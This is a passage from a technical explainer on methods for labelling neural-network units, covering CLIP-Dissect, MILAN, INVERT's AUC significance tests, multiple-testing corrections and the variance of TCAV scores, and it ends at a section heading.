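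One way to reduce the labelling work is to merge two datasets. Bykov and colleagues suggest joining a set of flower photographs and a set of celebrity portraits by labelling every flower "not a face" and every portrait "not a flower". They used a similar method to add written watermarks to ImageNet. The method fails if the new concept already appears, unlabelled, in the old photographs. It can also mislead if the two sets differ in style, because a unit that responds to the soft background of a studio portrait would appear to detect faces.

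CLIP-Dissect avoids the labels by using a second network. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, and matching pairs get similar lists. Oikarinen and Weng use it in three steps:

1. They compute how well each probing image matches each word on a long list, typically the 20,000 most common English words. These scores take the place of human labels.
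2. They record the unit's average activation on every image.
3. They choose the word that best fits the images that activate the unit most.

The last step uses the 100 most activating images, with slightly more weight on the strongest. A word scores well if CLIP gives it a high probability on those images, and loses points if it would also fit the top images of many other units in the layer. This penalty keeps vague words from scoring well on every unit. On the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as candidates, this score found the right class 95% of the time, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP scores.

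That 95% is higher than any of INVERT's ImageNet results and required no labels, although the two methods ran on different networks. The accuracy depends on the probing images. It was 70.5% with Broden photographs and 46.2% with the small pictures of CIFAR-100. Even with CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, CLIP-Dissect named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units. INVERT can't do this, because the AUC is undefined without positive examples. Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen hidden units.

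CLIP-Dissect works only on the kinds of images CLIP can handle, and Oikarinen and Weng say it would probably fail on astronomical images. The remedy is to replace CLIP with a specialised model. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) uses one trained on mammograms and their reports.

MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. They showed people the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, for 60,000 descriptions in all. The researchers trained one model on these to predict how a person would describe a set of regions, and another to predict how common a description is in general. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 candidate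 descriptions d for its regions E and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d).

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that people use for everything. On networks it wasn't trained on, MILAN produced descriptions closer to human ones than Network Dissection did. On an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, for example, MILAN's similarity score was 0.38 and Network Dissection's was 0.24. But MILAN mislabelled one unit's brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

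Newer methods rely on even more models. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them guides the next proposal. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that about a quarter of the concepts they found were missing from the predefined lists. INVERT is also limited to predefined concepts. Their labels for hidden units also scored higher than INVERT's on a benchmark that uses generated images, but this benchmark favours LINE because LINE searches with generated images.

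Bykov and colleagues object that using a second model to label units adds another system that nobody fully understands. If MILAN labels a unit "noodles", the unit might respond to noodles, or the captioning model might have misidentified a trombone, and a user can't tell which from the label alone. A second model also still depends on human labelling, because people wrote CLIP's training captions and MILAN's 60,000 descriptions, but a user can't easily trace a particular label back to them. With INVERT, anyone who has the activations and the image labels can recompute the AUC, calculate its p-value, and look at the photographs behind it.

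## What a p-value for a unit's label tests

Bykov and colleagues illustrate INVERT's significance test with Neuron 592, a unit in the feature layer of the vision transformer ViT B/16. A poor label, included for contrast, has a two-sided p-value of 0.35. INVERT's labels, found with several minimum concept fractions, all have p-values below 0.005. Bykov and colleagues present the test as a safeguard that Network Dissection lacks and needs, since IoU scores are often so low that a label could be a coincidence.

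The null hypothesis, as before, is that the unit's activations have the same distribution with and without the concept. Rejecting it doesn't show that the unit and the concept are strongly related or that the label is the best one. A large p-value doesn't prove a label wrong either, since a rare concept may have too few photographs for the test to detect a difference.

### Significance without strength

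Dividing the variance of U, given in the first section, by (nm)² gives the variance of the AUC under the null hypothesis:

variance of the AUC = (n + m + 1) / (12nm)

With 50 photographs in an ImageNet class and 49,950 outside it, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.041 under the null hypothesis. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis if the AUC is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5, so an AUC of 0.58 is enough. For a category with 5,000 photographs, the standard deviation is 0.0043 and an AUC of 0.508 is enough, although a unit with that AUC is useless as a detector.

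The smaller group limits the precision. Adding a million photographs without the concept would leave the standard deviation for a 50-photograph class at 0.041.

Applying the formula to the three labels for Neuron 88 shows how differently the AUC and the p-value can rank labels.

| Label for Neuron 88 | Photographs | AUC | Standard deviations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 150 | 0.960 | 19 |
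| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 350 | 0.923 | 27 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 800 | 0.823 | 31 |

All three p-values are very small, but the label with the lowest AUC has the smallest. Ranking labels by p-value would favour broad categories that the unit separates less well.

A wrong label can be statistically significant. In the check on Faster R-CNN's output units, which used 20,000 images, randomly chosen wrong labels had a mean AUC of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.025. For a concept present in 1,000 of those images, an AUC of 0.518 is significant, so a wrong label one standard deviation above the mean would be significant too. Chance explains some of that spread, especially for rare concepts, but some of it may reflect real differences in how a unit responds to other concepts. For example, a "dog" unit probably responds slightly more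 to cats than to bridges.

The formula also assumes no ties. With ties, *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* estimates the variance from the observed ranks instead. If a unit is exactly zero on 90% of photographs and tied pairs get half a point, the standard deviation for a 50-photograph class is about 0.021, roughly half the value without ties.

A rejection doesn't always mean the true AUC differs from 0.5, either. Suppose each photograph of a class is equally likely to activate a unit either more strongly or more weakly than nearly everything else. The true AUC is 0.5, but the AUC measured from samples of 50 photographs has a standard deviation of 0.071, so the test rejects about a quarter of the time. These rejections are correct, because the two distributions do differ. The Brunner–Munzel test, a related method, is better for testing whether the AUC itself is 0.5,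 because it doesn't assume identical distributions.

### Choosing the label first

These calculations assume that someone picked the label before looking at the activations. INVERT picks it afterwards, by scoring 1,473 concepts and keeping the one with the highest AUC. If a unit had no relation to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then by the normal approximation its best-scoring class would typically have an AUC of about 0.63 and a nominal p-value of about 0.001. The p-value would be below 0.005 about 92% of the time.

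So the bound reported for Neuron 592 is weak evidence by itself. The actual p-values may be far smaller than 0.005, and the labels could then easily remain significant after a correction, but we can't tell from the bound whether they are that small.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. A simulation in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* shows how large the effect can be. It used 160 samples from two classes, and each sample had 20,000 random features unrelated to its class. The classifier reached 91% test accuracy when the most promising features were selected using all the data, but only 45% to 56%, about chance, when they were selected using the training data alone.

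*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) criticises INVERT for treating units independently and not correcting for multiple testing. It instead controls the family-wise error rate over groups of units. The criticism is right about the procedure, since Bykov and colleagues use the standard 0.05 level. How much the missing correction matters depends on the AUC and the number of photographs. For a label that covers 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 photographs, a Bonferroni correction raises the required AUC as follows.

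| What the search chooses | Number of tests | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one label fixed in advance | 1 | 0.58 |
| The best concept for one unit | 1,473 | 0.67 |
| The best concept for each of 512 units | 754,176 | 0.72 |
| The best three-concept formula for one unit | about 100 billion | 0.80 |

The last row counts every formula of that length. Beam search scores only 38,298 candidates, but it uses the activations to choose them, so counting only those would understate the amount of selection.

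An ImageNet label with an AUC above 0.9 passes all of these thresholds, as do the labels for Neuron 88. A label with an AUC of 0.65 fails once the correction covers the choice of concept.

Rarer concepts need a higher AUC to pass the corrected test. For a Broden concept with ten images, a label needs an AUC of about 0.85 after correcting for the 1,105 ADE20k concepts, and about 0.92 after also correcting for 512 units. The mean AUC of INVERT's single-concept labels for the fourth layer of the ResNet18 scene classifier was 0.896. If many of those labels are for concepts with only a handful of images, a fair share could fail the corrected test.

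Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, address a related question: how far can a measured AUC be from its value in the whole population? Their bound holds for every concept on the list at once, so it remains valid for whichever one the search picks. With probability at least 1 − δ, no measured AUC is off by more than

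√( log(2k/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) )

where k is the number of concepts, N the number of images and ρ the concept fraction. For a single ImageNet class, with 1,473 concepts and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.33. A measured AUC of 0.96 would guarantee only that the true value is at least 0.63. With 5,000 photographs of the concept, the margin shrinks to 0.035. The bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about how activations are distributed, and the actual error is usually much smaller. But it does show how little 50 photographs can guarantee.

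### Testing on different images

Another solution is to choose the label on one set of images and test it on another. The search can try any number of labels on the first set, because only the best one is tested on the second. If the unit has no relation to any concept, that label's AUC will tend to fall to about 0.5 on the second set. The ordinary p-value on the second set is therefore valid for a single unit, although testing many units still requires a correction.

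The drawback is that each step has fewer images. Splitting ImageNet's validation set in half would leave 25 photographs per class for the test, so one unit would need an AUC of about 0.61, compared with 0.67 under a Bonferroni correction over 1,473 concepts. For 512 units the advantage disappears, because both approaches require about 0.72 or 0.73. Held-out testing helps most with formulas, because the required AUC for one unit stays at 0.61 even with billions of candidates.

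Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tested unit labels on images from the web. They trained an InceptionV3 network on ten scene categories from the SUN2012 dataset. They then labelled the 64 units of a late layer using *concept induction*, which searches a knowledge base for a logical description that fits one group of examples and excludes another. The first group was the test images that activated a unit to at least 80% of its maximum, and the second was those that activated it to at most 20%.

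For each label, they then retrieved up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They used 80% of the pictures for a first check, which a label passed if at least four fifths of those pictures activated the unit. Labels for 32 of the 64 units passed. They then used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the remaining pictures, about 20 per label, with pictures retrieved for other labels. Of the 32 units, 29 passed at the 0.05 level.

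The three failures were "cars", "plant" and "field". In the first check, 97.5% of the car pictures activated the "cars" unit, but so did 73% of the pictures for other labels. The Mann–Whitney p-value was 0.27. A high activation rate is poor evidence for a label unless the rate for other images is much lower.

Sen Sarma and colleagues didn't correct for testing 32 units. With a Bonferroni correction, "city", "bedroom, duvet" and "pole, handrail" would also fail, leaving 26, so most of the results are robust to the correction. The number of confirmed units is less stable. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman retrained the network and repeated the whole procedure in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), and 25 units passed the first check and 24 of those passed the second.

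In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use an image generator to create new images from each proposed label, then measure how often these images activate the unit. For one ResNet-18 unit, the rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" and 26% for "small round beards", although both labels came from images that strongly activated the unit. On a ResNet-50, the mean rate was 86% for their labels and 58% for CLIP-Dissect's, probably in part because their method discards labels that fail this check. The rate helps catch bad labels, but like the first check on SUN2012, it doesn't measure how often the unit responds to images of anything else.

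Testing on held-out images fixes the selection problem but not the problem of trivial effects. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) address both in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They studied how units respond to small patches of farm and plant photographs, most of which show mostly background. Their concepts were ranges of measured image properties, such as edge strength or texture. They chose concepts on 70% of the images and tested them on the other 30%, requiring both a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and an absolute *Cliff's delta* of at least 0.330.

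Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation, minus the share in which it has the lower activation. It equals 2 × AUC − 1 if ties count as half in the AUC. In the first section's example, ten of the twelve pairs were in the right order and two were in the wrong order, so delta is 0.67. A delta of 0.330 corresponds to an AUC of 0.665.

Dalal and colleagues tested 48,013 unit-concept pairs. Of these, 22,332 were significant, but only 13,164 also met the effect-size requirement. The difference between these two counts varied greatly across datasets.

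| Dataset | Images | Pairs tested | Significant | Also large enough | Share of significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,397 | 11,251 | 6,046 | 2,164 | 36% |
| OpenSprayer | about 10,000 | 9,989 | 3,888 | 2,195 | 56% |
| Oxford-102 | about 8,200 | 11,115 | 5,274 | 3,107 | 59% |
| Sugarcane | about 3,000 | 10,006 | 5,482 | 4,057 | 74% |
| WeedCrop | 2,822 | 5,652 | 1,642 | 1,641 | 99.9% |

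The larger the dataset, the more of its significant results were too weak to pass the effect-size rule. The formula for the AUC's variance predicts this pattern, though the datasets also differ in other ways. In WeedCrop, the rule removed only one pair, probably because many concepts applied to only a few held-out images. With eight such images, an AUC has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the rule adds almost nothing. If no unit had any relation to its concept, about 2,400 of the 48,013 tests would still be significant, so some of the validated pairs may be false positives, especially where groups were small.

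Held-out images from the same source also share its coincidences, so a grass unit could still pass a test for "cow".

### Comparing units with each other

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tests a different null hypothesis. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. The paper looks for similar units in TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. The tables describe emergency patients, and the concepts are diagnostic codes.

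They first computed the *mutual information* between each unit's activations and each concept, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They then derived two scores:

- *Saliency* measures how highly a unit ranks among all units for a concept. If p is the share of units with at least as much mutual information, saliency is −log p. With 2,304 units, the top-ranked one scores log 2,304, or 7.74.
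- *Selectivity* is the saliency for one concept divided by the sum of the unit's saliencies for all concepts. It would be 1 if the unit stood out for that concept alone.

The null hypothesis is that associations between units and concepts are exchangeable, so no unit tends to be more strongly associated with one concept than with another, and no concept with one unit than with another. Under this hypothesis, the p-value for saliency is p, and the p-value for a selectivity of s among C concepts is (1 − s)^(C − 1). Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of the two by 2NC, where N is the number of units, to correct for running both tests on every unit-concept pair.

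The saliency test compares a unit with the other units, so some unit always ranks first, even if none tracks the concept well. If every unit tracked it equally well, none would stand out. After the correction, saliency can't produce a significant result, because the smallest possible p is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is more than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

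For each of four prediction tasks, they examined the pair with the best combination of the two scores. Two of the four pairs were significant. In the model that predicted transfer to intensive care, a unit had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations (p = 0.000002). In the hospitalization model, a unit had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents (p = 0.006). The p-values for in-hospital death and critical outcomes were 0.89 and 1.00. The unit in the critical-outcomes model was the top-ranked one for its concept, but its selectivity was only 0.30. They found no grandmother cells, which are units that respond almost exclusively to one concept.

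The two significant results also depend on doubtful assumptions. The test treats a unit's scores for different concepts as independent, but diagnostic codes form a hierarchy. For example, cardiogenic shock is a kind of shock, which belongs to a broader group of symptoms. Knauer and Rodner mention both this and the possible effect of scarce data.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replace these assumptions with a *permutation test*. Saliency is now the mutual information, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and selectivity is one concept's share of the unit's total. The null hypothesis is that activations and concept labels are independent. To estimate the scores expected by chance, they shuffle which patient's labels go with which patient's activations and recompute the scores. Each patient's labels stay together, so the shuffling preserves the relations between codes.

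They also correct for the search by recording the highest score among all pairs after each shuffle. A real score is significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. They do this separately for saliency and selectivity, then combine the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction.

Fewer than 1% of the units were both significantly salient and significantly selective for some concept. The newer study excluded codes with fewer than 100 cases, and its best pairs involved conditions such as heart disease and depression, not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The earlier results may therefore have come from rare codes, although the newer study also used a later version of TabPFN and different scores.

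The same correction would suit INVERT. One could repeatedly shuffle the photographs' labels, rerun the whole search and record the highest AUC. For single ImageNet classes, the threshold would be about 0.66, close to the Bonferroni figure. For formulas, the correction would account for how much the candidates overlap, which simply counting 100 billion candidates does not. The test would still compare the unit with chance, not with a unit in an untrained network.

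## TCAV: testing a concept's influence against random image sets

*TCAV* (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts with a concept that the user chooses, whereas INVERT starts with a unit and searches for a matching concept. TCAV finds a direction for the concept in one layer, then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class. This comes closer than an AUC to showing what a network uses, because an AUC doesn't measure how later layers use a unit's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where the main example tests the concept of stripes on the zebra class.

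### From striped images to a score

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user does the following:

1. Collect images that show stripes, along with a set of random images. "Striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
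3. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe learns one weight per neuron, and these weights form the *concept activation vector* (CAV). It points from the random side of the probe's boundary to the striped side.
4. For each of many zebra photographs, compute the derivative of the zebra score along the CAV. This is the rate at which the score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in the striped direction.
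5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive derivative. This is the *TCAV score*.

The derivative is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score changes with each neuron's activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra photograph, the gradient is (2, −1), so the derivative is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6, or 1.0, and the photograph counts toward the TCAV score. For another, the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the derivative is −0.2, so that photograph doesn't count. If 80 of 100 photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8.

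A TCAV score near 1 means that a step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for nearly every zebra image, while a TCAV score near 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction. Like the AUC, the TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score of every zebra image by a negligible amount still gets a perfect 1.

### Separation and influence

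A CAV is itself a unit, and the probe's accuracy measures how well that unit separates the concept. The TCAV score measures how the class score responds to the unit.

The probe's accuracy has to be measured on held-out images. If a layer has more neurons than there are training images, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two sets of training images perfectly, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues found that, on held-out images, probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for people and objects became more accurate in later layers.

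A TCAV score means little if the probe's accuracy is low. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained probes on a melanoma classifier to detect signs that dermatologists look for. When they used random images for comparison, accuracy was only 50% to 65%, where chance is 50%. It rose to between 60% and 75% when they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

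High accuracy doesn't guarantee influence either. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues' probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer they tested. But stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only in a late layer, and results from the earlier layers suggested that these classes weren't sensitive to stripes. In a small network trained on synthetic shapes, the probes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, but the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

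Such contradictions are possible because each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so CAVs from two layers can represent different aspects of a concept. Complete disagreement was rare, with the layers evenly split for about 2% of the concept–class pairs in the ResNet-50 and 5.5% in the synthetic network. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which seems sensible because results from a single layer can be misleading.

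Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, so they must have relied mainly on the picture. The TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the training captions became less reliable.

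They then showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 people and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. The participants answered correctly only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The experiment is small, with three classes and two concepts, but it suggests that TCAV can track what a network relies on when the alternatives are clearly distinct.

It is less reliable when concepts overlap, because a probe can learn a correlated feature instead of the intended concept.

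### The original significance test

Training a probe on any two sets of images, even two random ones, produces a CAV with a TCAV score. To rule out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically trained each probe 500 times, keeping the concept images and drawing a new random set each time. They then used a two-sided *t-test*, which compares an average with a reference value, taking into account the spread between runs, to test the null hypothesis that the mean TCAV score is 0.5.

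"Dotted" was one concept that failed. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, some CAVs for "dotted" gave high TCAV scores for "zebra", which would have suggested that dots help the network recognise zebras. The scores weren't consistent enough across random sets, so the test rejected these CAVs. Among the CAVs that passed in that layer, "striped" was always the most important concept.

Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, but only for two hypotheses, and their charts cover far more. For the class "golf ball" in GoogLeNet, for example, they show three textures in each of ten layers, which makes 30 tests.

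A larger problem is that the user chooses the number of runs. Suppose the TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. The mean of 500 runs then has a standard error of about 0.007, and a mean score of 0.516 is significant at the 0.05 level even after the correction for two tests. With 5,000 runs, a mean of 0.505 would be significant. As with the AUC, a small p-value doesn't imply a strong effect.

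Nicolson and colleagues use a stricter version. They train 30 CAVs for the concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, which come from probes trained to tell one random set from another. The mean score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, but they measure it instead of assuming it. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. If both groups have 30 scores with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the random CAVs average 0.5, the concept's mean score has to reach about 0.60 to pass.

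In both versions, every CAV for a concept uses the same concept images. The test therefore measures whether the result holds when the random images change, but a different set of concept images, such as other pictures of stripes, might change the result.

### Why more data may not settle the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed how much a CAV changes from one random set to another. They proved that, under mild conditions, the sum of the variances of its entries shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The derivative for any one photograph is a weighted sum of those entries, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

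The TCAV score may not settle in the same way, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives. The table gives hypothetical derivatives for four zebra photographs, along the ideal CAV and along CAVs from four separate runs.

| Photograph | Ideal CAV | Run 1 (N = 100) | Run 2 (N = 100) | Run 3 (N = 10,000) | Run 4 (N = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.406 | 0.397 |
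| B | 0 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.004 | 0.006 |
| C | 0 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| D | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.36 | −0.307 | −0.292 |
| Mean derivative | 0.025 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With a hundred times as many random images, the errors are about a tenth as large, and the mean derivative settles near 0.025. But the derivatives for B and C are still positive in one run and negative in the other, so the TCAV score still varies between 0.25 and 0.75. Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs *borderline points*. Their derivatives can change sign together, as those for B and C do, because all the photographs in a run share one CAV. In the last layer before a linear output, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

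Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, put this into a formula. They treat the derivative for one photograph as normally distributed across runs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N. The probability that it comes out positive is

Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ is zero, the probability is 0.5 for every N. Each photograph's vote is then a coin flip with a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1.

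If μ is small but not zero, the sign eventually settles as the CAV is trained on more images. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, a CAV trained on 10,000 images gets the sign wrong about one time in six, and one trained on 90,000 images gets it wrong about one time in 700. A derivative that is exactly zero in every run never counts as positive, so a concept that has no effect on any photograph gets a TCAV score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the class score every time.

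In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, N ranged from 10 to 300. For one ResNet-50 layer, their fitted curve for the variance of the TCAV score is 0.0396/N + 0.00134. The standard deviation falls from 0.073 at N = 10 to 0.038 at N = 300, but it would have fallen to 0.013 if the variance had been proportional to 1/N. For one layer of a language model that classifies film reviews, the fitted variance levels off at 0.0226, a standard deviation of 0.15, so a user could easily get a score of 0.5 in one run and 0.65 in the next.

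Borderline points may explain only part of the plateau, and some of it probably comes from how the probes were trained. In the same ResNet-50 layer, the fitted curve for the CAV's variance also levels off, falling only about sevenfold as N rises thirtyfold, from 10 to 300. Those CAVs came from logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe. Wenkmann and Garreau also tried a simpler method, *difference of means*, which subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. With this method, the CAV's variance fell about 21-fold, and the TCAV score's variance levelled off at a quarter of the value it reached with logistic regression.

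The 1/N result also assumes that the concept images stay fixed. In Schnoor and colleagues' formula for difference of means, the variance of a CAV is the variance of the random images divided by their number, plus the variance of the concept images divided by theirs. With 50 concept images, 5,000 random images and equal variances, the random images contribute about 1% of the total. The CAV would therefore look very stable across runs with new random images, but a new set of 50 concept images could change it much more. As with the AUC, the smaller group limits the precision.

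### Averaging over many CAVs

The usual remedy is *Multi-TCAV*, which splits the available images into s batches, trains a CAV on each, and averages the s TCAV scores. If the scores are independent and equally variable, the variance of their average falls as 1/s. To get a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random images each. For a stable CAV, they recommend a single run with as many images as possible.

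Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting makes each CAV noisier. With only N/s images per batch, a photograph whose true derivative is positive is more likely to get a negative estimate, which pulls the average vote towards 0.5. If μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and there are 1,000 images, one CAV trained on all of them gets the sign right 99.9% of the time. If the images are split among ten CAVs, each trained on 100, each CAV gets the sign right only 84% of the time, so the average vote is 0.84. This average looks more stable, but it understates how clear the evidence is.

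### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

Their alternative, *α-TCAV*, trains one CAV on all the images and replaces the sign with a smooth function, so a derivative S contributes Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1. A derivative of zero contributes 0.5, and a small change around zero changes the contribution only slightly. The number α sets how steep the curve is. When α is very large, the curve is almost a step and the score is close to that of ordinary TCAV. When α is near zero, every photograph contributes about 0.5.

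Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α. Both depend on τ, the standard deviation of a photograph's derivative due to randomness in the CAV.

- **α† = 1/τ.** The contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the observed one and no prior reason to favour any value.
- **α\* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)).** The expected score is the same as for Multi-TCAV with s batches, but the variance is never higher.

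In the example with four photographs, suppose τ is 0.005 when N is 10,000. Ordinary TCAV gave 0.25 in run 3 and 0.75 in run 4. With α† the scores are 0.39 and 0.68, and with α\* for ten batches they are 0.46 and 0.57. Photographs A and D contribute 1 and 0 in every case, so the change comes entirely from B and C.

The next table shows the results of applying Schnoor and colleagues' formulas to one photograph, with 1,000 images, σ = 1 and, for Multi-TCAV, ten batches. "SD" is the standard deviation across repetitions.

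| Method | Mean, no influence (μ = 0) | SD | Mean, positive influence (μ = 0.1) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Multi-TCAV, ten CAVs | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| α-TCAV with α\* | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| α-TCAV with α† | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

For a concept with no influence, α\* reduces the variance of Multi-TCAV by about a third. An earlier version of the paper gave a reduction of roughly half, using an approximation that the revised version replaces with an exact formula. Schnoor and colleagues' simulations closely matched their predictions. Ordinary TCAV was overconfident in them, Multi-TCAV was underconfident, and α† fell in between. The match mainly confirms the mathematics, however, because the simulated derivatives came from the normal distribution that the formulas assume.

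α\* improves the estimate by removing the noise that comes from how a user happens to split the images into batches. Many different sets of batches could have produced the same overall CAV, each with a somewhat different Multi-TCAV score, and under the normal model α\* gives the average of all those scores. Training s probes also takes more computation than training one. For both reasons, Schnoor and colleagues advise using all the images for a single CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still makes sense for anyone who counts signs, since a single sign count is the least stable option when a concept has little influence.

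Neither value of α completely solves the original problem, because both grow with √N, which cancels out the shrinking error in the derivative. If a concept has no influence on a photograph, the contribution under α† is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how large N is. This is because the contribution equals 1 minus the one-sided p-value for the null hypothesis that the derivative is zero, and p-values are spread evenly when the null hypothesis is true. With enough data, even a trivial positive influence gives a p-value close to 0, and therefore a contribution close to 1.

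With a fixed α, the contribution approaches Φ(αμ) as N grows. This limit is 0.5 for a concept with no influence and increases with the strength of the influence, which is arguably what most users want to know. But derivatives have different scales in different layers, so the same α could give a steep curve in one layer and a nearly flat one in another, and scores from the two layers would be hard to compare.

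The original t-test also can't be used with a single CAV because it needs scores from many runs, so the uncertainty has to come from τ. For difference of means, a user can estimate τ without training more CAVs by measuring how much the concept images and the random images vary along the photograph's gradient. This estimate includes the uncertainty from having only a few dozen concept images, which the spread between runs with new random sets does not.

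## Whether the highest AUC picks the right concept

INVERT picks the concept with the highest AUC. This works in the earlier toy example of a unit that responds to pets, where "pet" scored 1 and "dog" scored 0.88. But a third of the images in that example were dogs. Adding 1,000 photographs without pets, none of which activates the unit, raises the AUC for "dog" to 0.9995. "Pet" still scores higher, but by so little that a single cat photograph with a low activation would reverse the order.

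### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this kind of problem. Both start from the correct concept for a unit and damage its labels:

- The *missing-labels test* removes each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- The *extra-labels test* adds the label to random other images until about twice as many carry it. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

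A useful score should fall in both tests. A fall counted if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units. The results are averages over eight groups of units, including output and hidden units of image classifiers, detectors of bird features, and output units of the language model GPT-2.

| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added |
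|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| "AUC" | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| "Inverse AUC" (INVERT's score) | 52.8% | 99.99% |

Correlation here is the Pearson correlation between a unit's activations and the labels. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, combines the share of the concept's images that activate the unit with the share of activating images that show the concept. IoU compares sets of whole images in these tests, not pixels.

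For Oikarinen and colleagues, a good label lets a person predict when the unit will be active, so their "AUC" treats the unit's activity as the truth and the concept label as the prediction. INVERT treats the label as the truth and the activation as the prediction, as one would when testing a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "inverse AUC" because it reverses the roles in their own, but it is the same measure that earlier sections call the AUC.

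### Why the AUC barely falls

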